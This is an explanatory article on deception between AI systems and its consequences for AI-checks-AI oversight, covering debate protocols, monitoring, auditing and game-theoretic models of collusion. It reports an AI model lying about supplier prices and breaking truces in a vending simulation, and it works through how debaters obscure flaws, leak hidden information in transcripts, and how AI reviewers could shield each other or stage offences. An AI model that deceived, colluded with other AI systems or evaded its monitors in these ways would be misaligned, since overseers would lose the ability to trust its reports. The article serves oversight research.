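# Deception between AI systems and what it means for using AI to oversee AI

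## What deception between AI systems is, and how AI systems are used to check each other

Deception between AI systems means that one AI system gets another to believe something false in order to bring about some result. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, describes a case from September 2026 in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), its account of AI models running simulated vending-machine businesses. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. The business magazine Inc. reported that AI models played the suppliers in an earlier run of the test, so the deceived supplier was very probably an AI model too.

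The same ability matters more when developers rely on one AI system to check another. They do this because models now produce too much work, and work that is too difficult, for people to review it all. One AI may argue against another in front of a judge, monitor it as it works, or question it about hidden behaviors. Each arrangement passes information between systems that could mislead each other.

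### What counts as deception

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors defined deception precisely enough to test in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition as three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition although it is false, and S does not believe it. In this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false. S doesn't need to believe the proposition is false, so a system that has no idea whether its claim is true can still deceive.

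Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. A signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and then a target decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for the move that suits its type (defending when strong, retreating when weak). A weak signaller that honestly retreats is attacked and gets 1 point, while one that defends avoids attack and gets 2, so the signaller always defends. The target does best not to attack defenders, since nine in ten are strong, but when the signaller is weak, the target acts on a false belief.

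The meaning of "intentionally" is contested. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define it in a way that experimenters can check. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as willing to take some other action, were that action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage standing if he were certain to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have lit the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. By the same test, the weak signaller intends to prevent an attack, because it would retreat if the target were certain to stay put.

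One could run a version of this test on Claude Opus 5.5, with a supplier already committed to $1.00, and see whether the false quote disappears. But the behavioural test matches the agent's own reasons only if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning roughly that it adapts to each change in its situation in whatever way serves it best, which a language model may not do.

Error is easily mistaken for deception because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In another run, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier a list of past prices, each 0.78 to 0.80 times the real one, a pattern that faulty memory does not produce.

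Bluffing is harder to separate from deception, because a bluff that works meets all the conditions for deception. A bluff is an action that represents a stronger position than the agent holds, in a game whose rules allow it. The weak signaller's defence is an example. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a poker bluff to illustrate the most sophisticated level of deception, because the player acts on a view of what the opponent will come to believe. But poker players have agreed to a game in which they know strong bets may come from weak hands. A machine that bluffs well has therefore shown that it can profit from a false belief, but not that it will create one when others are relying on its honesty.

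*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that true statements and strategic omissions can also meet the definition of deception. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis on language models that interact with one another, describes agents in a resource-gathering simulation whose planned deception consisted of keeping quiet. Checking individual messages cannot detect this kind of deception.

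A broken promise is not always a deception. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in a competitive version of the vending test, while a GPT model broke two and a Kimi model broke one. Breaking a truce was deceptive if the model already planned to break it when it agreed to it, but only unreliable if the model changed course later.

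### Why some researchers leave intention out

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on the study of animal signals. Definitions of this sort are purely functional, meaning that they depend on how a system's behaviour affects others and not on its inner states. Ward and colleagues report that some researchers avoid the word "intention" because nobody has defined it clearly for language models, and that others warn that words like "believes" and "knows" can lead people to see a human mind where there may be none. There is also a practical argument for functional definitions, since someone who acts on a false report suffers the same loss whatever produced it.

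A purely functional definition of deception is too broad. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes an imaginary machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and keeps quiet. A test based only on outcomes would classify it as deceptive in those cases, although nothing in the machine connects the silence to the trade.

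Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that benefit a model with falsehoods that don't. For example, denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while confessing to a trade that never happened brings no advantage. If a model tends towards false denials but not false confessions, that is some evidence that the benefit of misleading influences its answers. In guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism it suggested. Other experiments showed that what the recipient knew could change a model's preference for a misleading answer. So behaviour that looks deceptive sometimes is, but a transcript alone is not enough to tell.

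Smith and colleagues similarly distinguish deception from reflex. An opossum plays dead when threatened without working out what the predator will think, and a model that has learned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may be doing much the same. An experimenter can test for the difference by changing what the target appears to know and checking whether the behaviour changes too. This matters for oversight because a detector that works on reflexes might miss planned deception. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still don't have enough examples they can label with confidence to find out whether it would.

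The model's goal came from its instructions, which are quoted in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and say that only its bank balance after one simulated year counts. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows for an objective that someone else supplied, so the false soda price can still qualify as deceit. But the false price cannot show that the model arrived at a deceptive aim on its own.

### The coin-report game

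Much of the theory is based on a simple model called the sender-receiver game. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) uses a version in which a sender privately sees the result of a coin toss and reports it, truthfully or not, to a receiver, who believes or disbelieves the report. A coin has only two sides, so a receiver who disbelieves a lie ends up with the right answer. For example, the receiver could gain 1 point for a right answer and lose 1 for a wrong one.

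Vieira and Fontanari study opposed interests, in which the sender wins when the receiver is wrong. In each cell the sender's payoff comes first.

| Opposed interests | Receiver believes | Receiver disbelieves |
|---|---|---|
| Sender tells the truth | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Sender lies | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

With common interests, the sender also wants the receiver to be right:

| Common interests | Receiver believes | Receiver disbelieves |
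|---|---|---|
| Sender tells the truth | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Sender lies | −1, −1 | +1, +1 |

The opposed version is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. No fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium here. If the receiver always believes, the sender should lie. If the sender always lies, the receiver should disbelieve, and then the sender should go back to telling the truth. If a share *y* of receivers believe, lying earns the sender *y* − (1 − *y*) = 2*y* − 1 on average, and telling the truth earns 1 − 2*y*. These are equal, so the sender has no reason to switch, only when *y* = ½. The same calculation for the receiver shows that half the senders must lie. The report then carries no information, and the receiver does just as well by ignoring it and guessing.

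Shared goals remove the motive to mislead, but they don't guarantee honesty, because the players still have to settle on what the signals mean. In one equilibrium, one player always tells the truth and the other always believes it. In another, the first player always lies and the second always disbelieves. Both still score every time and nobody is deceived, because "heads" has come to mean tails. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random and the report carries no information.

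Finding an equilibrium does not show whether or how players reach it. Vieira and Fontanari modeled populations of senders and receivers who copy more successful peers. In an infinitely large population, lying spreads while most receivers are believers, then belief declines, and the shares of liars and believers keep cycling around one half. In finite populations, everyone in a given role ended up using the same strategy. Surprisingly, the role with less at stake was more likely to come out ahead.

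Reports in this game are cheap talk, meaning that sending one doesn't directly change anyone's payoff or commit anyone to anything. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) gave the receiver a detector that raises an alarm with some probability when the sender lies. Detectors tuned to catch more lies encouraged more honesty than detectors tuned to avoid false alarms. In some conditions, however, an accurate detector also benefited a deceptive sender who could adjust to it.

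AI agents learn strategies like these mostly through training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together, with separate or shared rewards, so each agent learns while the others keep changing. In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) regards games of partly shared interests as more open to deception than purely cooperative or purely competitive games, because they leave room for alliances and betrayals.

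A language-model agent is a language model that software connects to tools so that it can act over many steps, not just answer a question. The agents in the vending test search the internet, e-mail suppliers, move stock and keep notes. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

### Three ways of using one AI to check another

Oversight adds parties and evidence to the sender-receiver game. A less-informed overseer has to act on what a better-informed system shows them, and the designer tries to set incentives so that the system does best by reporting honestly.

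In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, which may be a person or a less capable model. The debaters see each other's arguments and often have material that the judge lacks, such as a document that the judge sees only through their quotations. The debater that persuades the judge receives the reward, so the game is zero-sum between the debaters. If developers also train the judge, they reward it for correct verdicts. A debater can mislead the judge by making a false claim, quoting selectively, misrepresenting what its opponent said, or giving an argument too long to check. Both debaters can also withhold points that would hurt them equally.

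In monitoring, one AI system reads another's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flags what looks like misconduct. Developers may add an activation probe, a small classifier used to detect properties such as lying from the model's internal states. The watched system is usually rewarded for finishing the task, and in some set-ups it loses part of that reward when the monitor flags misconduct. Developers judge the monitor by how much misconduct it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. The watched system can deceive the monitor by making harmful work look ordinary or by writing reasoning that leaves out what it is really doing. The monitor can also deceive the humans by reporting that all is well when it has seen misconduct.

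In automated auditing, an AI auditor investigates a target model by questioning it and testing it in invented situations. The auditor may also examine the target's training data or internal states before reporting any hidden behaviour to people. In experiments, researchers usually plant that behaviour themselves so that they can score the auditor against a known answer. The benchmark AuditBench, as Shkolnikov describes it, does this by further training models on synthetic examples of the behaviour. Some targets are also trained to deny what they do. A target can lie under questioning, or behave well because it suspects it is being tested, a suspicion researchers call evaluation awareness. An auditor can mislead the people who read its report by leaving out a finding or presenting a guess as fact.

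### Where opinions divide

Researchers disagree about whether such checks can still work when every party can model and mislead the others. Some argue that a system that gains from exposing its opponent's lies will expose them, and that a judge can understand an exposed lie even if they couldn't have found it alone. Sceptics expect collusion, in which AI systems meant to check each other work together against the overseer's interest, perhaps because they are copies of one model or have similar goals. Others think the outcome depends on the rewards, and look for scoring rules that make honesty the best strategy. One such rule is peer prediction, which scores an agent's report by how well it predicts other agents' reports, so it doesn't require knowing the true answer.

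Experiments can address much of this dispute. They can test whether agents trained only for reward learn to deceive, how machines behave in games that reward bluffing, and whether language-model agents mislead each other without being told to. They can also test whether oversight works when judges must reach the truth despite a lying debater, monitors must report the misconduct they see, and auditors must find what their targets conceal.

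## The view that an opponent will expose a lie

In the coin-report game, a receiver who faces a sender with opposed interests learns nothing, because they cannot check the report. Debate adds a second sender who benefits from exposing the first, and gives the judge something small to check at the end. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor reliably grade.

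### The game and its central claim

Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Debate is mainly a training method. Two copies of a model debate each other many times, and reinforcement learning reinforces the behavior that wins. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate, because it should by then give answers that would hold up in one.

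Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure after each statement and been wrong, so the debate should stop only when one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind.

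The judge in this example never hears about Bali's beaches or the weather in Alaska. A full case for either answer would be an enormous tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows only one branch. But if both debaters choose their statements well, the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves in a Go game can still learn which of two professionals is probably stronger by watching them play once.

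The argument rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. Suppose the debaters can see a photo of a cat, the judge can't, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice points to a small region and says it is the cat's green eye. Bob has to call it something else, say a blade of grass, and each new lie gives Alice another claim to attack. In this case, she can ask why there is no green just above or below it.

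If lying is harder than refuting a lie, Irving and colleagues expect both debaters to settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Neither has to lie, because both may defend the same answer. The researchers also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations. That would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though a debater might still struggle to prove to the judge that the other had lied. The researchers say that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question in each setting.

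### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues also make a mathematical argument for debate. They replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. On its own, such a judge can answer only questions in the class P, which are easy to compute. With one AI system supplying evidence, it can also settle questions in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check. For example, a filled-in sudoku is easy to check even when the puzzle was hard to solve.

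Now let Alice make a statement *x* and Bob make a reply *y*. Alice has a winning strategy if some statement of hers survives every possible reply:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula, which lets the judge decide harder questions. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in this class there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

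Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 169. Bob asks how many are in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice has to divide that half, and they repeat the process. After about ten halvings they are arguing about one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A range up to a trillion would take about 40 halvings.

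The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a form of cross-examination in which Alice writes out every intermediate result of a calculation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. For a calculation with about a million logic gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to locate the result Bob points to, one for the result itself and two for its inputs. More generally, they prove that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

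Both results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half contains the error, so he must be able to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues therefore present their theorem as an analogy, and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can deliberately put an opponent in this position, using what they call obfuscated arguments. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. They revised the rules to stop evasive answers, shifting definitions and other tricks, but found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

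Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of her assertions is false, but neither debater knows which. She can then split each assertion in two in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 steps, each equally likely to be the single false one.

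Suppose Alice's argument for F has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. Bob may have an excellent proof that F is false, but he can honestly say only that any particular step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the judge checks ten steps at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are true. Giving Bob access to Alice's activations wouldn't help, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

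If the judge distrusted every long argument in which each step matters, it would distrust some honest arguments too. An honest Alice might present 1,000 true steps, and a dishonest Bob might claim that one is wrong but that he can't tell which. The judge hears nearly the same exchange whichever of them is lying, and a spot check will nearly always favour Alice.

Factoring large numbers is an example. If someone multiplies two large secret primes, a fast test can show that the result isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. A debater who claims that the number is prime can split the possible factors into ranges and assert that each range contains no factor. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this pattern, since searching for factors is clearly harder than running the test. They found no such warning sign in their physics debates, though they hadn't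 systematically tested whether other experts could spot the flaws.

They conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough to check thoroughly, or so robust that it would take many errors to overturn them. If debaters are limited to efficient computation, debate can settle only questions in the complexity class MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA is roughly the set of questions for which somebody can write out a complete proof that a checker can verify in polynomial time using random numbers. Much of what experts know may fall outside MA, because they often rely on experience that they can't turn into steps a layperson could check.

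Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob then only has to find a bad step in a finished text. The 2023 preprint of the paper shows that under these rules the debater defending the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even if it can use only efficient strategies. But the debaters can no longer go straight to the part in dispute, as they could in the original game, and that was much of what made debate attractive. A system that had written a large piece of software, for instance, would have to document why every part of it works.

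### Prover-estimator debate

Another reply keeps the zooming in but gives Bob an easier job. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published it in 2025, and three new co-authors later found an error in a key definition. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrects it. Alice, now the prover, breaks claims into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, and she can't do that if neither of them can locate the flaw.

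The moves go in this order:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims, whose answers together determine whether the claim is true.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether it would make the claim true.
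5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim. It ends when a subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Let *p* be Bob's earlier probability that a claim is true, and let *m* be 1 if the drawn answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. Alice gains *m* − *p* if she said "too low", *p* − *m* if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains. Alice can therefore profit from an inconsistency between Bob's old and new probabilities only by predicting its direction. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces *m*. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob has been wrong for most of the debate, he still loses overall when the truth comes out. Alice also gets a small opening reward if an answer drawn from Bob's first probability matches hers.

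Consider the argument with 1,000 steps again, and suppose for simplicity that a person can judge any one of them directly. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that it could equally be any of them. That gives each step a 0.999 probability of being true and the conclusion a probability of 0, so Alice gets no opening reward. She picks a step and bets that 0.999 is too low. If the step is true she gains 0.001, and if it is false she loses 0.999. Since she can't tell which step is false, her average gain is

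0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Betting the other way also earns nothing on average, so the obfuscated argument no longer pays.

An honest Alice does hardly better. If all 1,000 steps are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same probabilities as before, she gains 0.001 every time, which is a very faint signal to train on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are combined. For the 1,000-step argument, a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

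Arguments that pool evidence can do far better. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would require overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. Each favourable study must have a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong before the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is only 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for an honest prover, Alice, and another for an honest estimator, Bob. If Alice has a stable way of breaking up the question and can answer every subclaim, she can get an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the number of times the debate narrows to a subclaim. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to roughly *P*/ρ^(*d*+1), where *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by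 answering correctly. Only the first guarantee requires stability, which means a correct but fragile argument may lose, but making a false argument fragile doesn't help it win.

This Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as she splits claims into only a few parts at a time. However, the proof builds him with a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him. His strategy also depends on Alice's, so he may have to keep adapting as she changes. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still get individual debates wrong.

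The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these weaknesses. Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob then either picks a subclaim at random to pursue or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Suppose she says that two thirds of the papers in a field support some claim, when at most half do. She must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks at random from those she counts as supporting the claim, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false report. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so Alice loses for relying on such a narrow majority.

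Honest play is now each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, and 200 runs catch it about 96% of the time. Checking everything would mean looking at 99³ papers or facts, nearly a million.

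Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the human judge questions and record the answers. The number of questions must be proportional to ρ^*d*, or about 1,000 for the 1,000-step argument. Debate can be used to avoid accepting such an argument, but not to determine with only a few questions whether it is true.

How much this matters depends on how often important claims rest on long chains of essential steps. Mathematical proofs do, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software. A single bug can also ruin a program, but they point out that a good set of tests gives many overlapping reasons to believe the code works, so no single reason has to be decisive.

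### Accurate claims with a hidden purpose

A debater can also mislead while helping the judge reach the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice, one of the debaters, can prove it in several ways. If she also wants people to blame poor maintenance, she can choose the evidence that points towards it. Her opponent, Bob, has no lie to expose because every claim she makes is accurate.

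Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's task objective, which here is to win, from its latent objective, which is any other effect it pursues through the exchange. The danger arises when many strategies win about equally often but have different side effects, because the debater can then choose one that serves its latent objective, and a judge who looks only at the verdict won't notice.

They show how this could work in a version of doubly-efficient debate for calculations that involve chance. In each round, Alice reports the probability that the next bit of a long calculation will be 1. Bob can accept her figure or stop the debate and have the judge test it by drawing samples. Samples are noisy, so the judge has to tolerate small errors. Alice takes advantage of this by adding a small amount Δ to every estimate if some hidden hypothesis is true, and subtracting Δ if it is false. As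 long as Δ is less than 1/(16*d*), her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the calculation's own probability of giving the answer yes. (Here *d* is at least 150, and is larger when small errors have more effect on the result.)

Each round reveals very little, like one toss of a slightly biased coin. But Alice always leans the same way, so someone who reads enough rounds can work out the direction. The information in each round is proportional to Δ². Holland and colleagues prove that over *T* rounds the total grows at least in proportion to *T*Δ², until the transcript reveals about all there is to know about the hypothesis. Until then, doubling the length of the debate doubles this lower bound, and halving the lean cuts it to a quarter.

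With *d* = 150, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400, and *T*Δ² reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. This is only a rough scale, because the theorem doesn't fix the exact number. Each round is one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at a time, so the leak would matter mainly in very long transcripts. Choosing which evidence to present about a bridge could influence a reader much sooner, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

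The theorem is about how much a reader could learn about the hidden hypothesis. What they learn may be true, so the theorem also doesn't show that the judge ends up believing anything false. It would be deception only if Alice used the same freedom to suggest something she doesn't believe. Holland and colleagues mention distorting the judge's beliefs as another possible objective but prove nothing about it. They do prove that a transcript can carry a message that the verdict doesn't reveal, which could matter if another AI system were reading the transcript.

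Their partial remedy lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last *W* rounds, as well as any single estimate. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but leaves a constant lean. With this check, an honest Alice defending a correct answer still wins at least three times in five. If she leans by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, she wins at most once in 150.

A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a lean of 1/(16*d*), the limit below which the original rules barely affected her chances. Catching a lean ten times smaller takes a window 100 times as long, which takes the judge more work to audit. If the window covered the entire debate, any lean small enough to escape detection would reveal very little, but the judge would have to examine every round, which debate was meant to avoid. The guarantee also applies only to a constant lean, and does not stop a debater from selecting true evidence for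 a hidden purpose.

### What the view depends on

Debate needs a judge who can recognise a good refutation. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions one already believes. A debate that follows a single line of argument may also rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. The judge also needs some way to check the debaters' claims. If nobody ever reveals how a coin landed, two debaters can't usefully argue about it, and the judge is in the same position as the receiver in the coin-report game.

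Occasional mistakes by the judge could do much more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary machine learning from labelled examples, where each wrong label leads to roughly one extra mistake. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct problems that debaters can learn with at most *D* mistakes from a judge who is always right. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* times *D*.

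The debaters also have to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using two copies of one model solves this, although it may make collusion easier. Rewarding both debaters whenever they seem honest would also be risky, since they could agree on a consistent set of lies. Irving and colleagues therefore insist on a zero-sum game.

Even then, training may not lead to honest play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Lechner and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Most earlier theory assumes that the debaters already know what will persuade the judge, but in training they have to learn it from the verdicts. In one of their examples, competing debaters can give wrong answers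 in half of the rounds, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore cooperative training, but their cooperating debaters act in good faith, which an overseer worried about deception can't assume.

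## The view that AI checkers and the systems they check will collude

Debate works only while the debaters remain opponents, and monitoring and auditing fail if the checker sides with the system it checks. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that setting AIs against each other stops working once they are capable enough to coordinate.

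### Deals that people can't join

Yudkowsky imagines one AI that designs tiny machines and another that checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. It doesn't need to know what the checker wants, since half a universe is useful for almost any purpose. For this to work, the checker has to verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, and approve the designs because of that commitment. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new AI inside its design, and the checker can see that this AI would divide the universe between them.

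People can't reason reliably about the code of systems far more intelligent than themselves, so they can't take part in such deals. Yudkowsky concludes that "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent".

The two AIs don't need similar goals to collude. Each only has to prefer half of the universe to whatever it would get if people stayed in control. Irving and colleagues require debate to be a zero-sum game, in which the debaters could not both gain from a deal, but developers can make only the score zero-sum. If both debaters also care about something outside the debate, as in Holland and colleagues' bridge example, they may both gain by misleading the judge together.

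Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences couldn't verify the commitment his bargain depends on, so his argument applies only to systems above that level, and *AGI Ruin* doesn't specify how far above. Other kinds of collusion require much less capability.

### Other routes to collusion

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) draws on a 2025 report by Hammond and co-authors about the risks of many AI systems interacting. That report treats collusion as one of three core failures, alongside conflict and miscoordination. An overseer often wants conflict between a checker and the system it checks, whereas collusion is dangerous because the systems cooperate too well.

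Yudkowsky's deal is an explicit agreement. Systems that interact repeatedly can also cooperate tacitly, each treating the other leniently because it expects the same in return. Copies of one model may make the same choice because they reason alike. A checker that shares the other system's aims has a reason to let misconduct pass even if it gets nothing in exchange. A measure that prevents one of these kinds of collusion may not prevent the others.

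### Two reviewers that meet again

Suppose two AI reviewers, A and B, check each other's work, and both sometimes break the rules. In each round, a reviewer either reports the other's misconduct or shields the other by keeping quiet. Reviewer A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B shields | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A shields | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A reports | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they meet only once, each gets a higher payoff by reporting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other shields, and 1 rather than 0 if the other reports. Both therefore report, which is what the overseer wants, although each would have got 3 rather than 1 if both had shielded.

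If they keep meeting, each can threaten to end cooperation for good. It shields until the other reports it, and from then on it always reports. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight a reviewer gives to the next round compared with the current one. (It can also stand for the probability that there is a next round.) Shielding forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Reporting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth

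5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Shielding is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threat is therefore enough to sustain mutual shielding if there is at least an even chance of another round, even if the reviewers never communicate. But always reporting is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ, so the calculation shows only that shielding can last once it has begun.

If an overseer raises the reward for reporting from 5 to 11, the threshold becomes (11 − 3)/(11 − 1) = 0.8, so the reviewers have to expect about five rounds in total rather than two. Each further increase raises the threshold by less, and reaching 0.99 takes a reward of 201.

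Large rewards also create a new way to cheat. With a reward of 11, the reviewers could take turns misbehaving and letting the other report it, so the overseer would be rewarding staged offences. Each reviewer would average 5.5 a round, more than the 3 from shielding, and this arrangement can last whenever δ is at least 0.1. A penalty for the offender helps. If the reported reviewer lost 5, the pair would earn 6 a round between them, no more than by shielding.

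Resetting a reviewer's memory between rounds removes the threat of retaliation, because the reviewer can't tell who reported it before. Each round is then as if the systems were meeting only once. The reset has to cover notes, shared files and logs as well as the model's own context, because any of these could contain a record of who made the report.

Random pairing makes retaliation rarer. Suppose ten reviewers are paired at random each round, and each retaliates only against a reviewer that has reported it. A reviewer that reports another then meets it again in about one round in nine, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But if everyone can see who reported whom, all nine others can retaliate, and the threshold falls back to 0.5.

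The best evidence for tacit cooperation comes from pricing experiments. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model that reasons in writing before it answers, set prices for competing firms. The agents tended to keep prices above the competitive level, even when instructed not to collude. The researchers could also steer an agent's reasoning towards strong collusion or strong competition, and another language model couldn't detect this from the written reasoning, which is a problem for monitors that rely on it. However, the firms in these experiments see each other's prices every round, which makes cooperation easier, and the results don't show that an AI reviewer would overlook misconduct.

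### Copies don't need a threat

Resets and random pairing won't help if all the reviewers are copies that reason alike. Suppose a reviewer believes the other will make the same choice it does with probability *q*. On average, shielding then earns 3*q*, and reporting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. Shielding earns more when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%, even if the two never meet again. With a reward of 11 for reporting, *q* has to be above 11/13, or about 85%, which exact copies might easily reach.

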